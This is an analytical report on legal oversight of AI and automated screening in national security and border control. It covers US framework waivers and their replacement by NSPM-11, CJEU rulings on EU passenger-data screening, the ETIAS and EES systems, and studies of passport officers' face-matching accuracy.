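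The framework gave few protections to the people AI was used to assess. If AI contributed to denying a federal employee access to classified information, the agency had to notify the employee and, where practicable, provide a human appeal. The framework had no such rule for travellers placed on a watchlist with the help of AI. It suggested that oversight officials make sure their agency could handle complaints, but travellers can't complain about the use of AI unless they know about it. The framework also stated that it created no rights enforceable in court.

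#### Waivers and who granted them

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any minimum practice, including human oversight, for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not use a waiver to allow a banned use.

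Before granting a waiver, the officer had to consult colleagues such as the civil liberties and privacy officers. The officer could not delegate the decision and had three days to report it to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year, but not what they were for. Civil liberties officers included the scope of the waivers and the reasons for them in their regular reports, which by statute go to committees of Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency.

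The White House framework's weak point was that it gave the Chief AI Officer conflicting duties. The same person promoted AI within the agency, removed barriers to its use, oversaw compliance, normally chaired the governance board and decided on waivers. The framework also called for an independent evaluation of each high-impact system "to the extent practicable", but it listed the Chief AI Officer among those who could carry it out, so an officer under pressure to deploy a system could also have evaluated it.

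### What replaced the framework

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies the rescinded memorandum as Biden's from October 2024. NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was written to carry out Biden's memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too, after less than twenty months.

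NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The policy is to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. No version appears to have been published as of early December 2026, though an unpublished one may exist. Nobody outside the government can therefore say which minimum practices or waiver rules now apply, or whether AI running on a national security system may make a final decision on admission.

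The White House memorandum provides for some oversight by requiring AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Agency heads remain accountable and may not use AI for unlawful surveillance. But the privacy laws the memorandum refers to protect American citizens, and most people whom border agencies screen for admission are foreigners. The old ban on automated immigration decisions protected foreigners in particular.

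The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights. The accusation may prove right, but that depends on the missing policy. If that policy closely copies the civilian rules, much of the 2024 framework could return under another name.

NSPM-11 also makes suppliers a weaker check on agencies. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable for a system that soldiers or border guards rely on in an emergency. But a supplier that discovers its face-search tool wrongly matches one ethnic group far more often than others cannot switch the tool off on its own and has to persuade the agency to do so.

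### Reasons for leaving security out

The legal argument for the exemption in Europe is that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could hardly have written detailed rules for intelligence services. This limit on the EU's power to legislate doesn't explain why a country should have no rules of its own, and the AI Act doesn't require governments to write any.

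According to the recital, public international law is also the more suitable framework for military AI, and ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, quotes the same reasoning from an early draft by the Council of the EU. This argument is of little use for border systems because international law has detailed rules on lethal force but nothing comparable on how an intelligence service should search faces at an airport.

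Secrecy is a better reason for an exemption, but it only justifies limiting who may read an impact assessment, since an agency can write one and keep it classified. The 2024 framework worked this way, giving the national security adviser full inventories and the public only the total number of waivers.

In NSPM-11, the White House argues that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed AI adoption while competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. Speed sometimes matters more than procedure. If an attack is expected tonight, few people would want a security service to finish a bias study first. But a short waiver deals with that case, and most border screening is routine work that goes on for years. Skipping accuracy tests may not even save time, because analysts then have to clear the false positives.

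The main objection to exclusion is that the agency that wants to use a tool decides whether its purpose is national security, and no supervisor learns of the decision unless somebody challenges it. Vogiatzoglou warns that some governments may stretch the definition of national security to cover border management, and cites as a bad precedent the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several European governments used against journalists and politicians. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* argues that turning methods of migration control into state secrets "simply increases impunity", and predicts litigation over the scope of the exemption. Governments could lose some of those cases, because the Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions strictly, but the agencies' own interpretation applies until then.

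### Can insiders do the checking?

Defenders of exclusion reply that secret systems can still be supervised, because judges, parliamentary committees and specialist inspectors can see what the public cannot. At Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, for example, judges approve surveillance warrants in advance and inspectors go through the agencies' records. An ordinary market regulator would struggle to get that kind of access.

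Courts have also forced some disclosure. Brouwer cites *ZZ*, a case about a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain refused to readmit on security grounds. Much of the evidence was secret, and the security-cleared lawyer who could see it on his behalf could not then discuss it with him. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the authorities must tell such a person at least the essence of the grounds, and that judges must independently check whether security prevents fuller disclosure. In the face-search example, this ruling could help the man at the border more than the AI Act would, provided EU law covers the refusal. But he would have to bring a case, and he may not know that software was involved.

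Inspectors can act without a complaint, but they need records. If no rule requires a service to measure how often its face searches are wrong, even an inspector with full clearance will find no error rate in the file. She could order a test if she has the power and the technical staff, but a committee of legislators with a few aides usually has neither the time nor the expertise. Written duties like those of 2024 would have given these reviewers records to examine.

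Their independence is not guaranteed either. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum three months before the framework's minimum practices were due to start. The civil liberties officers could still send the board their reports on waivers, but it could not open a new investigation into their contents.

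## Human review of airline passenger data in the EU

The EU requires authorities that screen airline passengers to keep records of how the system works, which inspectors need in order to check it. A person must also review every hit before the police act on it. Both rules come from a 2016 directive rather than the AI Act, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) later decided what they require in practice.

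### From a booking to a hit

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It can contain the passenger's name, contact details, itinerary, seat, baggage, travel agent and means of payment. Passengers supply most of this themselves, and the airline does not have to verify it. Each entry reveals little, but the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), known as *Ligue des droits humains*, notes that together the entries can show who travels with whom, how much money they have, and their diet or state of health.

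Under the PNR Directive, airlines send passenger name records to a Passenger Information Unit in each participating country. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the system's first two years. Software then compares every passenger's records with databases, such as national watchlists and the Schengen Information System, which holds European alerts on wanted people and objects. It also checks the records against preset risk criteria. One criterion might flag passengers who book at the last minute, pay cash and fly a route popular with drug traffickers. Another might flag luggage that does not fit the length of the stay.

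The criteria are meant to find people the police don't already know, whom a database check would miss. In one case the Commission describes, a unit wrote criteria after several drug smugglers were arrested, and these criteria led to a previously unknown passenger with four kilos of heroin.

When the software produces a hit, a staff member in the unit reviews it and either discards it or passes it on to the police, customs or another authority. If the unit discards the hit, the passenger will normally never notice. This is an advantage over systems like the one the EDPS described, where a human checks the match only after the police have arrested someone.

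If a unit writes its criteria by hand, the screening probably falls outside the AI Act on Brouwer's reading, but the directive applies whether or not the Act does.

### Two rulings

In 2014 the European Parliament asked the CJEU whether a planned agreement to send passenger records to Canada respected fundamental rights. In Opinion 1/15, the CJEU (2017) found that several provisions did not, including those on sensitive data, but it accepted the screening of all passengers. According to its press release, the automated analysis is intended to find risks from people the authorities do not yet know.

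In its opinion on the EU-Canada Passenger Name Record agreement, the EU Court of Justice required automated analysis of passenger data to use specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU has released opinion on EU-Canada Passenger Name Record agreement*. Because automated analysis always has a margin of error, the Court also required "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before any measure that harms a passenger (Verfassungsblog, 2017).

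The PNR Directive already contained a similar rule for the EU's own screening, but gave little detail on how to carry out the review. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU. On 21 June 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive, but read so many limits into it that one commentary's title, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, is hardly an exaggeration.

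The judges put great weight on the human reviewers. In their view, whether the system is suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the review. By that reasoning, if the review fails, so does much of the legal case for screening everybody. The CJEU therefore spelled out what it must involve:

- Criteria: each unit gives its reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the hit is discriminatory.
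- Threshold: the unit passes a hit on only if the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion.
- Records: the unit documents all its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- Priority: the police may not take a decision with serious effects on the basis of the automated result alone, and where appropriate they give the reviewer's finding preference over it.
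- Resources: the unit, its data protection officer and the national supervisor have the staff and equipment they need.

The Court also restricted the software, which may compare records only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert. The criteria for flagging passengers must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and even neutrally worded criteria must not put an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage. Units must revise the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the judgment adds systemic and compliance oversight to the real-time check of each hit. It also sets a standard of evidence for reviewers, which the AI Act's oversight articles do not.

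The authorities must also enable passengers to understand how the criteria and programs work, though they need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. Here the Court relied on *ZZ*, its ruling about the man whom Britain refused to readmit. Again, passengers may not know that there is something to challenge. The Commission found that national authorities publish general information online about the data they collect, but a passenger who is searched at the airport may have no idea that a booking rule led to the search.

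The judgment also bars governments from opening the records to their intelligence services for general monitoring, because the directive's list of permitted purposes is exhaustive. Intelligence services may still receive records to fight terrorism. At the time of the Commission's review, four countries had specifically allowed the records to be used for national security. This part of the ruling rests on the wording of one directive, so it would not settle whether a border force may share its camera stills with an intelligence service.

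### Why most hits are false

The CJEU found that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people whom the software flagged turned out, on review, to be wrong matches. It took this from the Commission's working document, which gives the shares of passengers flagged and passed on. Converted to numbers per million passengers, they look like this:

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
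| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Rejected on review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Passed on to the authorities | 400 | 1,100 |
| Share of hits rejected | 84% | 81% |

The Court's figure of "at least five out of six" is about 83 per cent, which fits the 2018 data but slightly overstates the 2019 figure, even allowing for rounding. The Commission warns that countries did not compile their statistics in a fully standardised way.

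As in the invented watchlist example, most hits can be false even though the software rarely flags innocent people. Suppose, generously, that all 1,100 passengers passed on in 2019 were real threats, that the 4,800 rejected were innocent, and that the software missed nobody. It would have wrongly flagged 4,800 of 998,900 innocent passengers, or 0.48 per cent, but about four in five hits would still have been wrong because innocent passengers outnumbered threats by about 900 to one.

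Real threats are presumably much rarer than that. If there were only 50 per million passengers and the software found them all, 5,850 of the 5,900 hits, or 99 per cent, would be false. The authorities would still receive 1,100 names, at least 1,050 of them innocent. For half the hits to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 50 passengers per million, 117 times fewer. Better software could cut false hits, but probably not by that much with only booking data. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, a commentary by a network of digital-rights groups, also attributes the high error rate to the rarity of what the system looks for.

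The rejection rate is also an imperfect measure of error. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because checking them by hand was too cumbersome without more data on the passenger's identity. Some of those passengers may have been the people the police wanted. When the unit did refer a passenger, it had judged only that the person merited further examination.

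The Commission took the figures as a sign that the system is well targeted, because the authorities receive data on only 0.11 per cent of passengers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of national privacy regulators and the EDPS, replied in a letter that the Commission's few success stories had to be seen against the mass of data processed. The success stories show that screening sometimes works, which the Court accepted as enough to make the system suitable in principle, but they do not show how often it works. The Commission concedes that it is often impossible to isolate what passenger records contributed to an investigation.

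### Whether the review can be careful

Reviewers can have enough time to examine each hit. Suppose a country receives 30 million passenger records a year. At the 2019 rate, its unit would get about 177,000 hits, or 485 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take ten people working full eight-hour shifts every day of the year, which a country with that much air traffic can afford. With only two people on duty, the unit would have two minutes per hit. The records arrive at least a day before departure, so reviews need not be done while a passenger waits.

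The reviewers' main difficulty is a lack of information. Some bookings contain little more than a name and a flight, and reviewers may be unable to identify a passenger with a common name without a date of birth. Passport data would resolve many of these cases, but airlines generally did not collect them on flights within the EU at the time of the Commission's review. Two EU regulations of 2025 govern the collection of such data for border checks and law enforcement, and should make some of these hits easier to resolve. Until the data are available, a reviewer has to choose between discarding a hit that may be a real suspect and passing on one that may be someone with the same name. The Court's threshold of reasonable suspicion favours discarding it.

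Hits from risk criteria are even harder to review, because no photograph or birth date could prove them wrong. The reviewer has to judge whether a late cash booking to a certain city is suspicious, and she rarely learns whether she was right. The Commission found that in some countries the police gave the units little feedback on the passengers passed on to them. In one country, the police believed they had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases, because that would itself be processing of personal data. Without feedback, a unit can't tell good criteria from bad ones, so it has to guess what to change in its regular revisions.

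The duty to exclude discriminatory results is similarly hard to fulfil. The directive forbids the units to process data on ethnic origin or religion, and their systems filter such data out. This prevents rules that openly target a religion, but it also makes it hard to find out whether a rule about routes or travel agencies affects one religion far more than others. The asylum system provider that FRA interviewed had the same problem. Such a pattern shows only across many bookings, so looking for it is a task for the data protection officer and the supervisor, to whom the Court gave access to the criteria.

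Experiments on face and baggage checks can partly show whether reviewers stay attentive when four in five hits are false. The simplest remedy for inattention would be to give reviewers fewer hits. In its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the EDPB takes the view that the facts on which a unit targets travellers must be able to support a reasonable suspicion before the screening starts, and that the later human review is an additional safeguard. Units that followed this would probably have to drop criteria as weak as a late booking paid in cash, which would reduce the number of hits. They would also lose some genuine leads, and they may well argue that screening is meant to find people who are not yet under suspicion.

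### Self-learning systems

Because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the CJEU barred the units from using self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. Its second reason was that AI can be so opaque that nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger. This would make the human review pointless and might deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

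Read literally, this does not cover most current machine learning. Developers usually train a model on past data, freeze it, test it, and replace it with a new version once someone approves the change. Such a model does not modify itself between flights. The same is true of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, if a unit uses a fixed version to pick out suspicious bookings.

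The Court's second reason applies much more widely, since a neural network that has stopped learning can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. The Court took both reasons from its Advocate General, who advises it on cases. According to EDRi, he emphasised that human review is effective only if people can understand why the algorithm produced a match.

The most convincing reading is that opaque frozen models cannot meet the judgment's other requirements, even though it does not ban frozen models as such. Reviewers need objective grounds for confirming a hit, and a judge must be able to examine the criteria. A points score with ten visible factors could meet both requirements, but a neural network that returns only "high risk" could not. A language model can produce a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not give the real reason for the result. Writing the criteria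 into the model's instructions would not be enough either, because the model would still determine how much weight each criterion gets. The same question arises with the EU's risk rules for visa-free travellers.

Machine learning is easier to justify at an earlier stage. An analyst can use it to search past bookings for patterns, turn a promising one into a readable rule, and test the rule before anyone applies it to passengers. In 2020 the Commission argued that this work requires years of data on all passengers, because some threats are rare or seasonal. The Court nevertheless limited general storage to six months. After that, a unit may keep a passenger's record only with objective evidence of a link to terrorism or serious crime. The limit protects privacy but may make the rules less accurate. For example, a rule tested only on winter bookings could flag many innocent people in July.

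### What governments did next

The limits on flights within the EU met the most open resistance. The Court allowed a country to screen all of these flights only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, the country may screen only selected routes or airports. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that the Council Presidency saw "strong operational reasons" to keep covering these flights and wanted to explore alternatives that might comply with the judgment. By November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to circumvent the ruling. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that the Commission told them governments wanted to comply.

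The case began in Belgium, where the Constitutional Court itself enforced much of the CJEU's ruling in *Judgment 131/2023* (2023). It annulled the provision that let the intelligence services use passenger records for general monitoring, and gave reviewers 24 hours to check each hit, under clear and precise rules. It also ruled that neither public prosecutors nor customs officers were independent enough to approve later requests for passengers' data, and let the data protection authority approve them until parliament chose another body. The court repeated the CJEU's wording on self-learning systems, which left the status of frozen models uncertain.

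In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the EDPB saw a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states, although some had started to adapt. It did not name the countries that lagged. It said that national supervisors reserved the right to act against incompatible laws, and reminded the Commission of its responsibility to monitor them.

There is little evidence from 2026. The EDPB reissued its statement in July but changed only a footnote, so its assessment still describes early 2025. In April, the European Commission's public web page on the system, *Passenger name record (PNR)*, still listed deletion after five years as a safeguard and did not mention the six-month limit that the Court had set for most passengers. Neither publication reports how many hits reviewers now reject or whether the units have written the objective criteria that the Court required.

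## Europe's travel authorisation and entry-exit systems

The EU's planned European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require travellers who need no visa, such as Britons, Americans and Colombians, to apply online before their trip. The system splits the work of writing the risk criteria, running the software and reviewing the hits among the European Commission, two EU agencies and an office in each participating country. In the EU's system for airline passenger data, a single national unit does all three.

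ETIAS is not yet in operation. The Commission had expected to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, according to VisasNews, a site on travel rules, but in August the EU postponed it indefinitely. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System (EES), a database of border crossings that is already running and that ETIAS will search. By mid-October there was still no launch date and nowhere to apply, according to *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026). Because ETIAS has produced no refusals or appeals to study, any judgement of it has to rest on its legal design.

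### From application to appeal

Suppose a 24-year-old waitress in Medellín, Colombia, applies to visit her sister in Madrid. She enters her passport details, address, education and job group, and answers questions, including some about criminal convictions. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the central software then compares her data with police, border, visa and asylum databases, checks her answers, searches a watchlist of suspected terrorists and serious criminals, and applies screening rules that flag certain kinds of traveller.

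If there is no hit, the software issues the authorisation and no official sees the application. If there is a hit, staff in a Central Unit at Frontex have 12 hours to check whether the data really match. If the data don't match, the staff delete the hit and the authorisation is issued. If the data do match, or if doubts remain about the applicant's identity, a national unit takes over and issues or refuses the authorisation. It normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application, but it can ask for more documents and, in exceptional cases, an interview.

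The country whose data caused the hit usually decides. If a screening rule caused it, the country where the applicant plans to stay first decides, in this case Spain. A refused applicant gets an email that names the national unit, gives the legal ground and explains how to appeal. Any appeal takes place in the country that refused her.

| Step | Who does it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the risks | European Commission | European Commission |
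| Writing the risk indicators | Central Unit at Frontex | Frontex |
| Supplying watchlist entries and alerts | National authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency | Whoever entered the record |
| Building and maintaining the software | eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large databases | eu-LISA |
| Automated checks and verification of hits | Central Unit at Frontex | Frontex, under the EDPS's supervision |
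| Issuing or refusing after a confirmed hit | National unit | That country, before its own courts and privacy regulator |

The Commission also influences the number of hits, though less visibly, by deciding how closely two records must agree to count as a match. A loose rule on the spelling of names finds more people who use aliases, but also flags more people who merely share a suspect's name. Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law, reproduces part of a decision that amends the matching rules. The Commission says national experts helped to draft the amendment.

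### Rules about groups

The ETIAS regulation's chapter on the screening rules and watchlist defines the rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The Commission first describes the risks, partly from statistics on which groups of travellers overstay or are turned away at the border. According to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the Commission's decision links sets of traveller characteristics to specific risks. The Commission must review these risks at least every six months. The Central Unit then turns them into indicators, which combine traits such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and job group.

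The indicators may not use information that reveals race, religion, political opinions or several other protected traits, and may not be based solely on sex or age. The chapter does not ban indicators based solely on nationality, though it describes an indicator as a combination of data.

Suppose one indicator covers Colombians aged 18 to 30 who live in Medellín and work in restaurants. Even if 3 per cent of them overstay, compared with 1 per cent of all visa-free travellers, 97 of every 100 people flagged would have gone home on time.

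The Central Unit's check does not help those 97. With a watchlist hit, its staff may notice that the applicant was born twenty years after the suspect. With a screening-rule hit, they only confirm details the applicant supplied herself, such as that she is 24, lives in Medellín and works in a restaurant. Staff in the national unit are the first to judge whether she is a risk.

In these cases the European Union's regulation forbids the national unit to decide automatically and requires an individual assessment. The rule is strong in principle, but the form doesn't cover the waitress's savings or her reasons to return home. Unless the officer asks for documents, he has little to assess except the traits that triggered the flag.

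The rules avoid the opacity that worried the CJEU in its ruling on airline passenger data, because an officer or a judge can read a short list of traits. If the Commission or Frontex used machine learning to find the correlations behind the indicators, the statistics and the rules would probably count as a single high-risk system under the draft guidelines on the AI Act. However, AI components already in the EU's large databases have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act.

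A subtler weakness is that refusals can become part of the evidence for the rules that led to them. The rate at which ETIAS has already refused a group is one permitted source for defining risks. If an indicator leads officers to refuse more young Colombians, the higher refusal rate becomes evidence that young Colombians are a risk. Nobody can check whether those refusals were right, because the applicants never travelled. Overstay figures from EES are better evidence if they are accurate.

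The Central Unit writes, tests, evaluates and audits its own indicators. A Screening Board of national units, Frontex and Europol advises it, and a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises the Screening Board. Riehle's *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (2025) describes the Guidance Board as independent, although its members include a Frontex representative. FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* reports that the board discussed the criteria for assessing indicators in advance. In April 2026, still before the launch, it discussed how to evaluate the rules before and after use, according to FRA. But neither board can veto an indicator. The EDPS has to audit the Central Unit only every three years, while the Commission reviews the risks about every six months.

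### Who answers for a refusal

Suppose the Spanish unit refuses the waitress because of the indicator. She learns that she "poses an illegal immigration risk", but the regulation does not require the notice to mention the indicator. If she appeals, Spain can defend its officer's assessment, but it did not write the indicator, and the underlying statistics may come from other countries. A Spanish court can annul the refusal. It cannot strike down a rule set by an EU agency and would have to refer that question to the CJEU. Without a referral, the rule still applies to other young waitresses from Medellín.

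Responsibility is even harder to trace when a second country objects. Suppose Spanish and Italian records both match the waitress, and Spain is responsible because its record is newer. Spain must consult Italy, and if Italy does not reply within 60 hours, that counts as approval. If Italy objects, Spain must refuse her travel authorisation, except for a narrow option to admit her to Spanish territory only. An objection from Europol would not bind Spain's national unit. Italy must give its reasons in the file, but the regulation exempts Spain from adding its own. The waitress would have to appeal in Spain against a refusal that Spain could hardly have avoided.

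The CJEU dealt with a similar arrangement for visas in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020). It ruled that a country that refuses a visa because of another country's objection must name that country and disclose the essence of its reasons. The refusing country's courts cannot decide whether the objection was justified, so the applicant has to challenge it in the other country. If the CJEU applies this to ETIAS, an applicant refused because of another country's objection may need a lawyer in each country.

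The national unit must refuse a travel authorisation if the Schengen Information System lists the applicant's passport as lost, stolen or invalid, or contains an alert that bars the applicant from entry. The officer can establish that the alert concerns someone else. If it does concern the applicant but should have expired, only the country that entered it can correct it.

The regulation's compensation clause adds to the confusion because it lets people who suffer damage claim against a member state or eu-LISA but does not mention Frontex, which writes the indicators and verifies the hits. Frontex can still be liable as a data controller under the EU's general data-protection rules, but an applicant would have to know that those rules exist and that Frontex was involved.

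Supervisors will find it much easier to trace responsibility. The system must record each operation, the data behind the hit and the staff member who assessed the risk, and that person must record the justification. The EDPS and the national privacy regulators can inspect these logs and must cooperate with each other. This process is much better documented than an intelligence service passing on an unexplained face match. The accountability gap affects applicants, and a refusal notice that identified the body whose data or rule caused the hit would close much of it. Publishing the exact traits would be riskier, since applicants could claim another occupation.

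### Is a hit a decision?

A government can argue that a hit is not a decision because an official always makes the final one. Whether that is true affects the traveller's protection, because Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows exceptions, for instance where EU law authorises the decision, but then requires safeguards.

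The CJEU considered a similar argument in C-634/21, a consumer credit case it decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her and received only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision.

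The CJEU disagreed, holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the referring court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also noted that under a narrower reading, the customer could get an explanation from neither the lender nor the agency, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having decided anything.

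Frontex produces the flag and the Spanish unit signs the refusal, much as SCHUFA and the bank divided their work. But whether the SCHUFA ruling applies here depends on how much the Spanish unit relies on the flag. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, calls SCHUFA a clear-cut case because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, and expects the test to be harder to apply elsewhere.

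For ETIAS, refusal rates would be the obvious evidence of how heavily officers rely on an indicator. If national units refuse 950 of the 1,000 people an indicator flags, it plays nearly the same role as SCHUFA's score. If they refuse only 100, officers are evidently relying on something else. Reviewers of airline passenger data rejected about four in five hits, so the SCHUFA ruling would be difficult to invoke there. Frontex will have to publish the number of refusals by nationality and legal ground, but not by indicator. A lawyer will therefore struggle to prove reliance on a particular indicator, even though the authorities will hold the data.

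If the waitress won that argument, her main gain would be a firmer right to meaningful information about the logic behind the risk flag. Article 22 of the GDPR would also give her a right to human intervention, but the ETIAS regulation already requires an official to assess her case. An officer who approved every flag without thinking would be breaking the ETIAS regulation regardless of the GDPR.

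The SCHUFA ruling applies less well to database hits. Where an entry ban obliges the national unit to refuse an application, the hit alone determines the outcome. But a human official normally decided on the ban before entering it in the database, so the refusal is not solely automated, even if nobody reconsiders the ban.

The ruling is least useful for consequences short of refusal. A national unit with doubts can issue the authorisation but add a flag recommending a closer check on arrival. Only border authorities can see the flag, and the right of appeal covers only refusals. The waitress might spend an hour answering questions in a side room at Madrid airport without learning why, and this would probably not count as a "similarly significant" effect under Article 22.

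Drawing on a survey of European migration systems, Palmiotto finds that only favourable decisions are fully automated, such as ETIAS approvals and some Norwegian residence permits. Nearly all other systems assist an official, so the law's special protection for automated decisions applies mostly to people whose applications were approved. She proposes asking what a system's output does, which may be to assign a file to a caseworker ("automated triage"), mark someone for investigation ("automated suspicion") or help to prove a fact ("automated evidence").

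Her best example of suspicion is a British tool for detecting sham marriages. It sorted couples into green and red categories. Officials made all the decisions that followed, which included raiding homes to see whether couples shared a bed, asking about their sex lives, and delaying weddings by up to seventy days. Couples who eventually married had no refusal to appeal, but they had suffered serious intrusion because of a score.

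Palmiotto would judge such systems by the older rules for the human activity they support. Under those rules, suspicion has to be reasonable and concern the individual, even when software generates it, and evidence has to be open to challenge. She points out that the CJEU took this approach in its rulings on passenger data, without asking whether the screening was fully or partly automated, and that the resulting transparency rights are stronger than those in the GDPR or the AI Act.

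Her approach suits ETIAS better than SCHUFA does, because the waitress would not have to prove that the Spanish officer simply approved the system's result. She would only have to show that her age, job and city cannot by themselves justify suspecting her. But the approach has limits, because the passenger-data rulings concern terrorism and serious crime, and a court may accept weaker grounds for asking a visitor to prove that she can afford her trip. Palmiotto's criticism that the AI Act underrates systems which only assist also has less force here, because the Act always treats profiling systems on its list as high-risk.

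### Queues and missing records at the border

EES replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU. When they arrive, a border guard or a self-service kiosk records their passport details, a facial image and fingerprints. When they leave, the system matches the exit to the entry, counts the days and lists those who seem to have stayed too long. National border forces collect the data, and eu-LISA runs the central database.

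EES started in October 2025, and temporary EU rules let countries introduce it in stages. They could begin at a few crossing points, operate without biometrics for the first 60 days and suspend the system when waiting times became excessive. Every external crossing point was due to use it fully from 10 April 2026, but countries could still suspend it for short periods during the next 90 days. The rules allowed a 60-day extension of that period to cover the summer.

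They had reason to want this leeway. According to VisasNews, the Commission acknowledged that some countries had trouble with kiosks, with registering biometric data properly and with passenger flows at peak times. It also credited EES with detecting forged documents, identity fraud and overstayers. EES remains in use, but its failures delayed ETIAS.

Small delays add up quickly at a border. Suppose 300 passengers arrive on one flight, registering each one takes 90 seconds longer than stamping a passport did, and six officers are on duty. The flight then takes 75 minutes longer to clear. An officer who spends five minutes on a doubtful fingerprint match keeps everyone in her queue waiting, and her supervisor sees the queue but not the mistake she avoided. Even if she is able to understand and override the system, she may not have time to. Hurrying officers is also unlikely to help them compare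 faces accurately.

ETIAS reviewers have hours or days to decide, so they face a different kind of pressure from officers at a passport desk. If another country or Europol is consulted and does not reply in time, the lack of a reply counts as approval, which favours the traveller. No comparable rule protects a traveller whose fingerprints the scanner at a passport desk fails to read.

Suspending biometrics is therefore a sensible safeguard in itself. Under the EU's expert guidelines, trustworthy AI should have a fallback plan, and a border chief who can switch off the fingerprint scanners has the kind of control that oversight rules are meant to provide. Guards can still examine the passport and check the police databases. Losing a means of catching someone who travels under two names is a real drawback, but guards may gain time to look properly at each traveller.

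The fallback causes more trouble later if it leaves gaps in the records. If guards skip only the biometrics, the passport data still link an exit to an entry, unless the traveller has changed passports in between. If they record nothing, a traveller who entered in May and left during a suspension in July can look like an overstayer. She can rebut this with tickets or other credible evidence, but she first has to learn that the records suggest she overstayed.

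Once ETIAS starts, such a gap could prevent her next trip. The software will check whether EES has ever reported her as an overstayer, and a national unit will have to assess a hit caused by a busy afternoon at an airport in another country. openDemocracy's *Travel authorization in the EU* criticised ETIAS early on for relying on databases that may contain inaccurate data, and the EES rollout makes that concern more concrete. The gaps can also distort the overstay statistics behind the screening rules. If suspensions happen mostly at holiday airports in July and August, the nationalities that fly there in summer will appear to overstay more than they do.

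Border forces could prevent much of this by logging when and where they suspended EES, so that eu-LISA can mark the affected records and leave them out of the overstay statistics. The national unit would then know that an exit record may be missing only because border forces suspended EES during a long queue.

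## Experiments on officers who check faces and baggage with machines

When border forces suspend fingerprint checks because of a long queue, guards have more time to look at each face. Psychologists have tested whether people notice mistakes, their own or a machine's, in experiments on passport officers, airport screeners and a much larger number of volunteers. In some experiments people catch most of a machine's errors, while in others they adopt its wrong answers or overrule its right ones.

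### Passport officers on their own

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, ran their main test at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Students carrying numbered cards walked up to the desks of 30 officers. Each officer typed the student's number into a laptop, saw a photograph for up to ten seconds and decided whether it showed that student. Officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14 per cent of the false ones. Real impostors would probably be accepted more often, because these photographs were only days old and the researchers had to pick each false one from a small and varied group of students.

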